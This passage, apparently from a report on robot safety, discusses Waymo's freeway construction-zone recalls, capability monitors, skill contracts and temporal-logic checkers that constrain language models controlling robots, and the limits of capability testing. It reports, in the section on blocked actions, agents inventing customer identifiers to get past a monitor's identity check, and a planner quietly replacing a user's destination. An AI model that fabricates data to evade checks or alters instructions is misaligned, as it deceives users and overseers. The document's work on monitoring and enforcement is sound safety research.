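Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with temporary freeway construction zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to handle construction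 zones better, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened despite the update.

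Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept driving on city streets. At the end of November, it still had no final fix for closed lanes.

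Checking the car's location could not have prevented these incidents, because Waymo permitted its cars to use those freeways. The cars had to detect the closures from signs and cones. If the perception software misses the cones, neither the planner nor a monitor that relies on the same software receives any indication that the lane is closed. The monitor could correctly report that the cameras, steering and brakes were working while the car drove towards a road crew.

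Even a robot that correctly detects a limit may respond wrongly. Waymo says that in the spring incidents the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on a separate recall over flooded roads, explains that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down, but not stop.

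The cars had kept using their freeway driving capability, and people eventually withdrew it from the whole fleet. They left city driving in place, much as a monitor would remove "hand over" and leave "pick". California's order came six days after the incident on Route 101, but a monitor in the car would have had seconds to act.

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The crash figure is consistent with the state's decision, because a crash rate averages over all the miles the cars drive, and a car that passes through a work site without hitting anyone adds no crash to it. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still pose an unacceptable danger to road workers, which the average might not show until a car had hit someone.

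### Missed faults and the choice of thresholds

A monitor measures only the abilities in the graph. Jatzkowski and colleagues left road works out of their knowledge base "for simplicity", which was reasonable in a proof of concept. But a motorway graph built from that knowledge base would contain no skill for handling a lane closed by cones, so every node could have a perfect level while the car drove into the closed lane.

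Pfab and colleagues tried to make omissions less likely by merging six published descriptions of the driving task into one general graph. They then compared it with other references, including a manoeuvre from the German driving test. The graph covered the manoeuvre, although it included keeping to the right only as part of obeying traffic rules. Engineers still need a way to measure each ability.

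For the counter arm, the hardest fault to measure is a missed person. The marker on the cupboard reveals a smeared lens, but it may be in plain view while someone is standing behind the open fridge door. Every level in the graph then stays the same, because the detector produces no position error for a person it hasn't detected. A second sensor that fails in different ways would help. If a proximity sensor on the arm detected a hand while the camera detected nobody, the monitor could set the level for detecting a person to zero.

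Even an accurate monitor needs a rule for combining levels, and the choice affects what the robot does. With the smeared lens, the three inputs to "hand over a cup" average (0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8, so an averaging rule would let the arm continue. The worst-node rule avoids this, but in a large graph it causes false alarms. If each of 20 nodes independently drops below its threshold 1% of the time, at least one does so

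1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of the time. The worst-node rule is also too strict where a machine has two ways of doing the same thing. A car that can find its lane with either a camera or a map needs only the better of the two.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Schubert and colleagues' 50% is the midpoint of their scale, and they didn't derive it from the chance or severity of a crash. The 0.28 m limit for the hard-shoulder vehicle is easier to defend because it belongs to a stated safety goal. Even so, a stricter threshold blocks more good actions as well as more bad ones. Suppose the counter arm's lens is smeared during 10 of every 1,000 hand-overs. A threshold of 0.5 might block 6 of those 10 and 5 good hand-overs, while a threshold of 0.8 might block 9 and 50. Preventing those 3 extra bad hand-overs means refusing 45 more good ones. That is probably worthwhile for boiling tea but not for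 cold water, and the arm has no sensor that can tell them apart.

A threshold can also conflict with a limit elsewhere in the specification. At a level of 0.5, the counter arm's error in locating a person is 0.2 m, and the monitor would still allow a hand-over. But the separation distance of 1.23 m is based on an error of 0.1 m, and the larger error increases the required distance to about 1.33 m. The controller therefore has to recalculate the distance whenever the level changes, or the monitor has to withdraw every behaviour that relies on the 1.23 m as soon as the level falls below 1.

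## Restricting a language model to declared skills

When the monitor withdraws "hand over" because of a smeared lens, the counter arm stops holding out cups only if the language model has no other way to make it do so. Some developers base their whole safety argument on this kind of restriction. They accept that nobody can list everything a large language model might decide, so they list the skills it may call instead. If those calls are the model's only way to move the robot, the list limits what the robot can do, whatever the model decides.

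### HomeBody's library of skills

In HomeBody, a Stanford and Caltech system from September 2026, a vision-language model (GPT-6 Astra in the demonstrations) directs a Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of skills: pick, place, open drawer, pick from drawer and navigate. The skills share one interface, through which the model gives a skill a target and gets back a result. The target for "pick" is an object in the robot's camera image, and the target for "place" is the point in space where the robot should let go. The skill then determines the motion. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backward. If an action fails, the skill can retry it, or the model can use the reported result to choose a different action.

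The system also has a spatial memory. Huh and colleagues first let the robot explore an unfamiliar kitchen and store its camera and laser scanner data, which Astra used to build a simulated copy of the room. In one demonstration, a person asked for medicine that was out of the robot's view. The model used stored images to find the right drawer, and the robot fetched the medicine and handed it over.

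The developers can replace Astra with another model without changing the skills, so any limits built into the skills still apply. Anyone who had measured how often Astra chose correctly would have to repeat the measurement with the new model.

Declaring a skill by name alone limits the model very little, since "pick" covers a knife as well as a spoon. To limit the model usefully, an engineer also has to state when it may call each skill and on which targets.

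### What a skill contract contains

A skill contract states what must be true before a skill starts (its preconditions) and what should be true when it ends (its postconditions). A common notation is

{P} skill {Q},

which means that if P holds and the skill runs to completion, Q holds afterwards. An engineer can chain such contracts by checking that the postconditions of each step imply the preconditions of the next, much as in the assume-guarantee reasoning for software components.

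*Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) extends a skill's contract to list the capabilities the skill needs from the robot's body, such as a type of gripper or sensor. This links the contract to the rest of the specification, so if the counter arm loses its camera, every skill that lists the camera becomes unavailable.

Even simple preconditions rule out many sequences of skill calls. *MoMaStage* (2026) describes a two-armed mobile robot by its location and whether each gripper is full, then records which skills may follow which. The counter arm has one gripper. It may pick or open a drawer when the gripper is empty, and place, pour or hand over when it is full. These five skills give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five calls, but only 70 satisfy the preconditions if the gripper starts empty.

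Contracts also limit parameters, the values that the model supplies with a call. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) restrict a simulated rover's destinations to a square 16 m across, and their software rejects any coordinates outside it.

The table gives a contract for the counter arm's "pour" skill.

| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters | A cup from a list of known cups that hold at least 250 ml; an amount from 50 to 200 ml |
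| Required capabilities | Locating people to within 0.1 m; estimating the load from motor torques |
| Preconditions | The gripper holds the teapot; the load is at most 2 kg; the camera shows that the cup is empty; nobody is within 2 m of the cup |
| Limit during the skill | The tool moves at no more than 0.3 m/s |
| Postconditions | The teapot is upright and still in the gripper; the load has fallen by the requested amount |

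The 2 m distance comes from the arm's other figures. Pouring takes about 1 s, and the detection may be 0.1 s old when the skill starts. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in those 1.1 s. Adding the intrusion distance and the two position errors gives 1.97 m. If the detector locates everyone correctly and nobody runs, the teapot is upright again before anyone can reach the cup.

### A rule across skills

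Some dangers depend on the order of calls. The counter arm can't tell hot tea from cold water, so its engineer might decide that it should never hand anyone a cup it has filled. People would take the cup from the worktop themselves. The contracts for "pour" and "hand over" can't express this rule, because each covers a single call.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, can express it:

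G ( pour(c) → ( ¬handOver(c) W emptied(c) ) ).

In this formula, c is any cup, G means "at every step", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The operator W, or "weak until", means that the condition before it holds until the one after it becomes true, or forever if that never happens. So after pouring into a cup, the arm may not hand it over until someone has emptied it. The arm cannot reliably detect whether a cup has been emptied, so emptied(c) becomes true only when a person confirms it with a button.

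A program can check the rule by keeping one mark for each cup. Pouring into a cup sets its mark, the button clears it, and the program blocks any hand-over of a marked cup.

Suppose someone standing well away from the worktop asks for tea, and the language model proposes this plan:

1. pick(teapot)
2. pour(blue cup, 150 ml)
3. place(teapot, mat)

The checker follows the plan without moving the arm. Picking up the teapot fills the gripper, as "pour" requires. The amount is within range and the cup is on the list. After step 2 the blue cup has a mark, but no hand-over follows, so the checker accepts the plan.

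If the person adds "and bring it to me", the model might add two steps:

4. pick(blue cup)
5. handOver(blue cup)

The checker rejects the plan before the arm moves because the blue cup still has its mark at step 5, even though each call can satisfy its own contract and the sequence of skills is one of the 70 that the gripper allows. It returns the rule and the number of the step that breaks it. The model can then go back to the three-step plan and tell the person that the tea is ready.

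If the software checked each call only immediately before carrying it out, it would still refuse the hand-over, but by then the arm would be holding a full cup of tea in front of someone with their hand out. Checking only the whole plan when the model writes it isn't enough either, because nobody knows at that point whether a child will be standing beside the cup at step 2. The software therefore has to check the order of the steps in advance, and each step's preconditions again immediately before carrying it out.

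### From the Safety Chip to verified plans

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) enforced such rules on GPT-4. They translated each rule, such as "never pick up phone", into temporal logic and had experts check the formulas. Software compared every action GPT-4 proposed with the formulas, blocked forbidden ones, and gave the model an explanation so it could try again.

In simulated household tasks, GPT-4 with the rules only in its prompt obeyed them in 54% to 62% of runs, depending on the tasks and the wording. With enforcement and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in 100% of runs and still completed 98% of its tasks. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, compliance was 34% with the rules in the prompt and 100% with enforcement. However, the simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the robot test assumed correct formulas and no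 mechanical failures.

Later models follow written rules better, but enforcement still makes a difference. Liu and colleagues tested a drone and a rover in simulation, then a humanoid and a four-legged robot with simulated skill calls. Their planner can't command a robot. It sends proposals to a separate program, which checks that

- the skill exists on that robot,
- its arguments are valid and match the user's request,
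- the step comes next in the agreed workflow,
- the robot's state satisfies the preconditions, and
- any value that had to come from another robot has arrived.

When the planner was given all the rules but nothing enforced them, 23% of the steps sent to the robots in the first set-up and 26% in the second were invalid. With enforcement, none were. The team had deliberately introduced faults into 8 of the 20 missions in each set-up, so these percentages don't show how often the planner fails in ordinary use. Some of the faults, such as a robot becoming unavailable, appeared only after planning, so no prompt could have prevented them, which supports checking each step just before it runs. But the team chose faults that its checks covered, so the result with enforcement is little evidence of how well the checks would handle other faults.

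One failure in these tests was harder to detect than an invented skill. A user asked for a red cube to be taken to the "rooftop helipad", which was not a known location. The planner invented a skill when it had no list of skills, but with the full list it replaced the helipad with a real location called "dropoff". This call would have passed any check that only compared names with the list. The program blocked it because a rule forbids the planner to replace a destination the user specified.

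Other work in 2026 checks whole plans before they run. *VASO*, by Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), has a language model write both the skill and its temporal-logic rule, for example

G ( person_observed → X stop ),

where X means "at the next step". A model checker then looks for violations in the plans that the skill produces, and any counterexample goes back to the model, which rewrites the skill. On tasks for a wheeled robot and a drone, compliance with the rules reached 97.2%. A developer can have the checker reject the remaining plans, so this figure measures the quality of the skills more than the limit on the robot. The guarantee itself depends on whether symbols such as person_observed correctly reflect what is happening around the robot.

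*SOTERIA*, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), combines both checks for software agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files. In its main example, a user wants to cancel a reservation. The model plans to look up the booking, check that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. The verifier rejects this plan because the airline's policy also requires checking that the passenger hasn't already flown. Once the model has a plan, a monitor checks every call as it happens.

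Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA had no rule violations, while no alternative obeyed every rule in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Most of this improvement came from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding reusable sub-plans and the monitor reduced them to zero. The plan mainly helped the model finish the task after the monitor had blocked an action. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA succeeded on 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative.

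A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers spent a few hours per benchmark checking the drafts and filling gaps. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Zero violations therefore means that the agents obeyed the final rules, but not that the first version was complete.

### Translating rules into formal language

An engineer could write the rule about filled cups by hand in a few minutes. But a household might want dozens of rules, and most people can't write temporal logic, so developers want language models to translate the rules into it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and concludes that this translation is the main bottleneck.

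In a benchmark called Planetarium, a model translates a description of a task into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal in a form that planning software can use. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations matched the task, compared with 34.2% for the best model with extra training. A plan built on a wrong translation could pass every formal check and still be for a different task.

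GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models have done much better on a narrower task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the available actions and objects and asked them to translate only the goal. Each model translated 92% to 96% of the 90 goals correctly.

Half of those goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, and the right answer was to say so. Each model wrote a goal anyway in two to four of these 45 cases. This is probably the worst kind of error for a safety rule. For example, the counter arm's vocabulary has no symbol for temperature, so "never pour anything hot near the baby" has no correct translation. If a translator returned a rule about the teapot, the parents would think they had covered the danger, but the rule would not apply to a jug of boiling water.

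Translating the whole problem is harder than translating the goal. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026), software checked that each translation was valid and solvable, and a second language model compared it with the original description. Translations could pass all these checks and still differ from the benchmark's reference version. This also happened in runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

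A safer arrangement is to translate the rules once, during design, and have an engineer check them before the robot uses them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*. A language model helps turn a machinery-safety standard into formulas, and ordinary software applies them while the robot is running. One of the formulas requires a distance between the robot and a person of

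d ≥ v_max T + 1.5 d_brake,

where v_max is their maximum relative speed, T is the time from image capture to decision, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. For the counter arm this gives 3.1 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.225, or about 0.65 m, roughly half the 1.23 m from the separation formula in ISO 10218. The rule leaves out how far the person walks while the arm is braking, as well as the sensor errors. It looks cautious because it multiplies the braking distance by 1.5, and an engineer who checked only its syntax would accept it.

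### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Even with correct rules, blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues highlight *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of software agents, rather than robots, that handled airline and retail requests. A monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. When the monitor blocked them, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. They recovered from a blocked action at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the complex retail tasks.

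The study used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. Dantas and colleagues give both this result and the Planetarium range their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", meaning the true values probably differ substantially. SOTERIA's results on similar tasks also suggest that much of the problem comes from blocking an agent without leaving it a workable alternative.

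A robot can act on information that its language model has invented. In the drone and rover tests, Liu and colleagues corrupted the coordinates that the drone sent after finding a victim. Without enforcement, the planner estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. They solved this by letting the planner write only "victim" as the destination. The checking program looks up the coordinates when the rover is about to leave, and blocks the step if they are missing or invalid. An engineer could do the same for the counter arm by having "pour" take the cup's position directly from the camera, so that the language model never supplies it.

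A robot that stops partway through a task can be dangerous. An arm may be holding a pan of hot oil when it stops, whereas a booking agent that stops halfway leaves the customer without a refund. Every contract for the counter arm therefore needs to include a safe way to end the task from any point, such as setting the teapot upright and putting it down on the nearest clear part of the worktop.

### The cost in ability

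A short list of skills can also make a robot much worse at its job. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports how the data company Toloka tested several ways of using general-purpose models to control a two-armed robot. Each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into a container. In the harder one, it had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two.

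| Method | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra chooses among predefined motions | 25% | Not reported |
| Jev, a classifier model, chooses among predefined motions | 0% | Not reported |
| Conventional control software written by Astra | 60% | 30% |
| Astra controls the motion directly from images | Not reported | 90% |

The tests differed in difficulty, so the gap between 25% and 90% doesn't exactly measure how much the restriction lowers the success rate. But direct control had the harder test, so the difference in difficulty can't explain its higher success rate. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even with only 20 scenes. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 47% for 5 successes in 20 and about 70% to 97% for 18 in 20.

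The two versions also differed in their input as well as in how much freedom the model had. Toropov describes the restricted version as choosing motions from text descriptions, whereas direct control used camera images, which may explain some of the gap. The results come from the company blog of Toloka, which sells datasets and promotes its own ranking of models. They are evidence that one set of predefined motions worked badly on one robot, but they don't establish that skill libraries work badly in general.

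Other results favour ready-made components. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* covers research in which models that control robots by writing code did poorly when they had to start from low-level commands. The effect of a skill library seems to depend on how well the skills fit the task, how much each skill does, and the level of the control interface.

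A developer can recover some of the lost ability by making each skill do more. HomeBody's "pick" handles the whole grasp, including retries. But a checker that follows only the skill calls cannot check what the robot does while a skill runs, so bigger skills leave more of the robot's behaviour constrained only by the limits on speed, force and separation. Even a skill that runs as intended can cause harm if the model uses it for a harmful purpose.

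## Measuring what the assembled robot can do

In the tests that Toropov reports, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it controlled the robot's arms directly than when it chose among predefined motions. Some evaluators conclude from results like these that a capability is a property of the model, control interface, tools and body together. They argue that it therefore has to be tested on the assembled robot and can't be determined from the documentation for each part.

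If they are right, no supplier can fill in the two unknown entries in the counter arm's profile, because the language model's developer has never connected it to this arm and the person detector's manufacturer has never tried it in this kitchen.

### Twelve models and four control interfaces

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how much the interface matters. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models on several simulated bodies. These included simple machines such as a pendulum to balance, the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, the G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm in kitchen scenes. They also tried some models on a real Go2. The models could control a robot in four ways:

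- In direct control, the model chooses every motor command or, for the arm, every small movement of the hand.
- In programmatic control, it writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands.
- In reinforcement learning, it sets up a reward and trains a small neural network by trial and error, then lets the network drive the robot.
- In policy control, it gives instructions to a network that someone else has already trained, such as a walking controller or a VLA.

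Direct control of a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each command, to estimate what the model could do if it were fast enough. They didn't need to pause for the arm, because it doesn't fall over while waiting for a command.

| Body | What the model controlled | Result |
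| --- | --- | --- |
| Panda arm | Each movement of the hand | The models completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks |
| Panda arm | Each movement of the hand, with a cursor for measuring distances | Claude Mythos Preview completed 32% of trials on ten of the tasks, against 6% without the cursor |
| Panda arm | A VLA whose proposed movements it could accept, change or replace | Every model did far better than in direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |
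| Go2 | A Python program driving the motors | The best models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Go2 | Speed and turning commands to a trained walking controller | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| G1 humanoid | Motor commands, or a controller that the model wrote or trained | No model ever stood it up from the floor |

The results with MolmoAct, the VLA, are probably the best evidence for testing the whole robot, because an assessor who tested only the parts would have expected too much of the combined system on some tasks and too little on others. On the standard tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any language model supervising it. Mythos Preview, the strongest model at direct control of the arm, reduced MolmoAct's success more than two older Claude models did, because it overrode good proposals too often. Berman and colleagues then set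 three new tasks, none of which MolmoAct could do alone. With Mythos Preview supervising, the combined system solved a significant portion of them. An assessor who relied on MolmoAct's own results would have wrongly concluded that the robot could do none of them. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because there were only 36 trials per model.

Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do inside a robot system. A company that deploys a robot will probably give the model a trained controller, so the model won't have to drive the joints itself. An assessor who had seen only the 5.5% figure might conclude that a language model can do little with an arm. That conclusion would be badly wrong for an arm that also had a VLA.

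The performance of later models also depends on the interface. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts when it chose positions for the gripper and other software worked out the joint angles. When Astra had to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only 5 seconds because the model was too slow. Even with the easier interface, Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts.

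An assembled robot can also be more dangerous than its parts suggest. On the real Go2, Berman and colleagues drew a crosshair on the camera image to help Claude Opus 4.6 steer. The model recognised a small trash can ahead, noted that it was left of the crosshair and decided it was safe to proceed. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast spotted its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. These are single incidents, but they would have been hard to predict from a data sheet.

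### Tools that measure the scene

The cursor in the Anthropic study was a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move it to any point and get the identity and distance of the object there. In 50 trials, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 to 16. Depth maps, which are images showing the distance to everything in view, made little difference. For the Go2, a line of text giving its heading in degrees helped in every configuration. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly needed better orientation, and that another view of the scene was less useful.

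*Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with more tools. The study ran two language models on the same 60 simulated tasks, with and without software they could call to find an object, measure the distance to a point or suggest how to grasp something.

| Model | Successes with camera images only | Successes with measuring tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
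| GPT-6 Astra | 38 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The weaker model with tools did better than the stronger model without them, so a buyer who compared only the models would have chosen the worse robot. Gemini's failures without tools were mostly spatial. In one episode it identified the right bowl and plate, then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 cm while trying to centre it over the bowl. The simulator supplied exact depth measurements, which a real camera can't, but the system also completed eight of nine trials on a real arm.

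Even small omissions can lower a score. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes tests in which researchers removed one component at a time from a robot system. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average run time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the system completed two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and succeeded only after someone added an instruction to hold the handles.

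Suppose a software update gives the counter arm's language model a cursor. The arm's table of figures would stay the same, since its body, sensors and list of five skills would not change. But the arm might become several times better at finding a cup, or a knife at the back of a drawer.

### A humanoid in ten tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test that let models practise before scoring them. The benchmarking firm gave each model control of a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and pouring water through a coffee dripper. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted ten new episodes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, starting each with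 a fresh copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded in every episode of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor-belt assembly tasks. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of the successes, and Astra succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes in the other six tasks. A perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a robot with a 74% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten.

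A successful episode can still be unsafe. The pour-over task allows the robot to spill up to 5% of the water. If the counter arm were pouring 200 ml of fresh tea, it could spill 10 ml of very hot liquid on someone's hand and still succeed under this rule. A safety assessor would have to record where the liquid went.

The tasks and practice differed between this test and Anthropic's, so comparing the results does not measure how much language models improved at using a humanoid in the four months between them. In July no model could get the G1 off the floor, and in November every model could walk it to a goal. A fair comparison would also need matching low-level controllers, because a model that can call a ready-made walking controller has a much easier job than one that has to command 29 joints, even with the same body.

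Running the same test on successive models gives a fairer comparison. The robotics company XDOF did this with Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

### What robots do reliably in ordinary use

People who use a robot every day need it to work almost every time. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is a February review for the research organisation Epoch AI. It assessed 14 tasks on reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new objects and places), and sorted them into five stages.

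| Stage | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
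| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Companies can design a warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Navigation is also more forgiving than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 cm off course crossing a room but not reaching for a glass.

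A success rate of 99% would be poor for the counter arm. If it handed over 20 cups a day, it would fail about once every five days, and a person's hand would be next to the cup each time.

Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless someone has demonstrated it. Li and colleagues' comparison supports this advice with MolmoAct's published results on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or changes the tasks in the kind of scenes Anthropic used. MolmoAct averaged 1%. An assessor can therefore infer little from its success on the standard tasks about how it would perform in a kitchen where someone has moved the plates.

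The review predates GPT-6 Astra, so some of its entries are probably out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked, across five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November, but most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

### Floors and ceilings

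A successful trial shows that the robot can do the task under the conditions of the trial. After a failed trial, the robot might still succeed on another attempt or with a different set-up, such as other tools, so a measured score is a lower bound on what it can do.

To put this more exactly, let S(x) be the success rate in set-up x, which specifies the model, interface, tools, body and amount of practice. Let X be every set-up in which the robot might operate. For a dangerous task, an assessor wants to know the highest success rate that any of them could produce,

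C = max S(x), for all x in X.

Testing set-ups x₁ to xₙ establishes only that

C ≥ max(S(x₁), …, S(xₙ)).

Chance can also make a measured rate higher than the true rate, so even a floor needs a margin for error. A bound requires a ceiling, which is a number c such that S(x) ≤ c for every set-up x in X, including untried ones.

XDOF's T-shirt task shows how misleading a long run of failures can be. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, robots had made 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt in Ember-0, and all of them had failed. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of 143 failures would be

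(1 − p)¹⁴³,

which is below 5% for any p above about 2.1%. An evaluator could reasonably have reported a success rate below 2.1% for the systems tested. But that figure did not apply to the next model, and GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded the shirt. It did not even apply to every robot of the time. Months earlier, Rivière and Denain had described robots from the company Physical Intelligence that folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, which is a closely related task.

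Inferring inability from a parts list can fail in the same way. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes 15 household challenges he designed to be hard. He thought some, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months using only cameras. To spread peanut butter, its robot judged the force from how the knife bent and crushed the bread. Holson cautions that the robots might still fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

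A finding that a model fails at a task can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete a set of robot-dog tasks by itself because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do every task that the human teams had completed, about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. Progress can resume even after a year without any. Playground found no measurable improvement on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a large improvement in the following three months.

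### Narrowing the gap

Evaluators can reply that measured performance, though only a lower bound, is close to the most the robot can do if the test gives the model the best tools available, time to practise, and many attempts. There is good evidence that all of these matter. In the Anthropic study's simpler tasks, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, and most of the newer models' advantage came from later attempts. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with astonishingly good results after five iterations. A test that stopped after the first attempt could have missed both improvements.

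Extra software can also make up for missing skills. The Decoder reports that a code-writing system called CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks, although it had only low-level commands. CaP-Agent0 uses a supervisory agent to combine several candidate solutions into one. Removing a robot's ready-made skills therefore does not reliably make it incapable if the model can still write code for the motors.

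Repeated attempts matter for safety because a harmful action may have to succeed only once. If an arm had a 5.5% chance of completing some dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may fail at one task every time for the same reason. Still, a low score on single attempts is weak reassurance about a robot that can keep trying.

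Failure after generous help is more informative to an assessor than failure on a first attempt. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, a model had to plan the Go2's whole route down an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any trial, even after twenty practice runs. This is fairly good evidence that these two models could not complete the longer course through this interface.

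It is much weaker evidence about other models and interfaces. The best model in the Anthropic study completed 5.5% of the arm tasks by direct control in July. In September, using only camera images, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of Li and colleagues' tasks, altered versions of tasks from the same benchmark family. Both the model and the interface had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but 5.5% was clearly not the limit for language models.

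The number of trials also limits what testing can show about rare failures. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the counter arm scalds someone in fewer than one in a thousand hand-overs, an evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a scald, presumably with a dummy hand. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials a day, so this would take about a week. At the $5 per episode that Toropov reports for Astra, it would cost $15,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 17 years and cost $15 million, and the evaluator would have to repeat the trials whenever the model changed.

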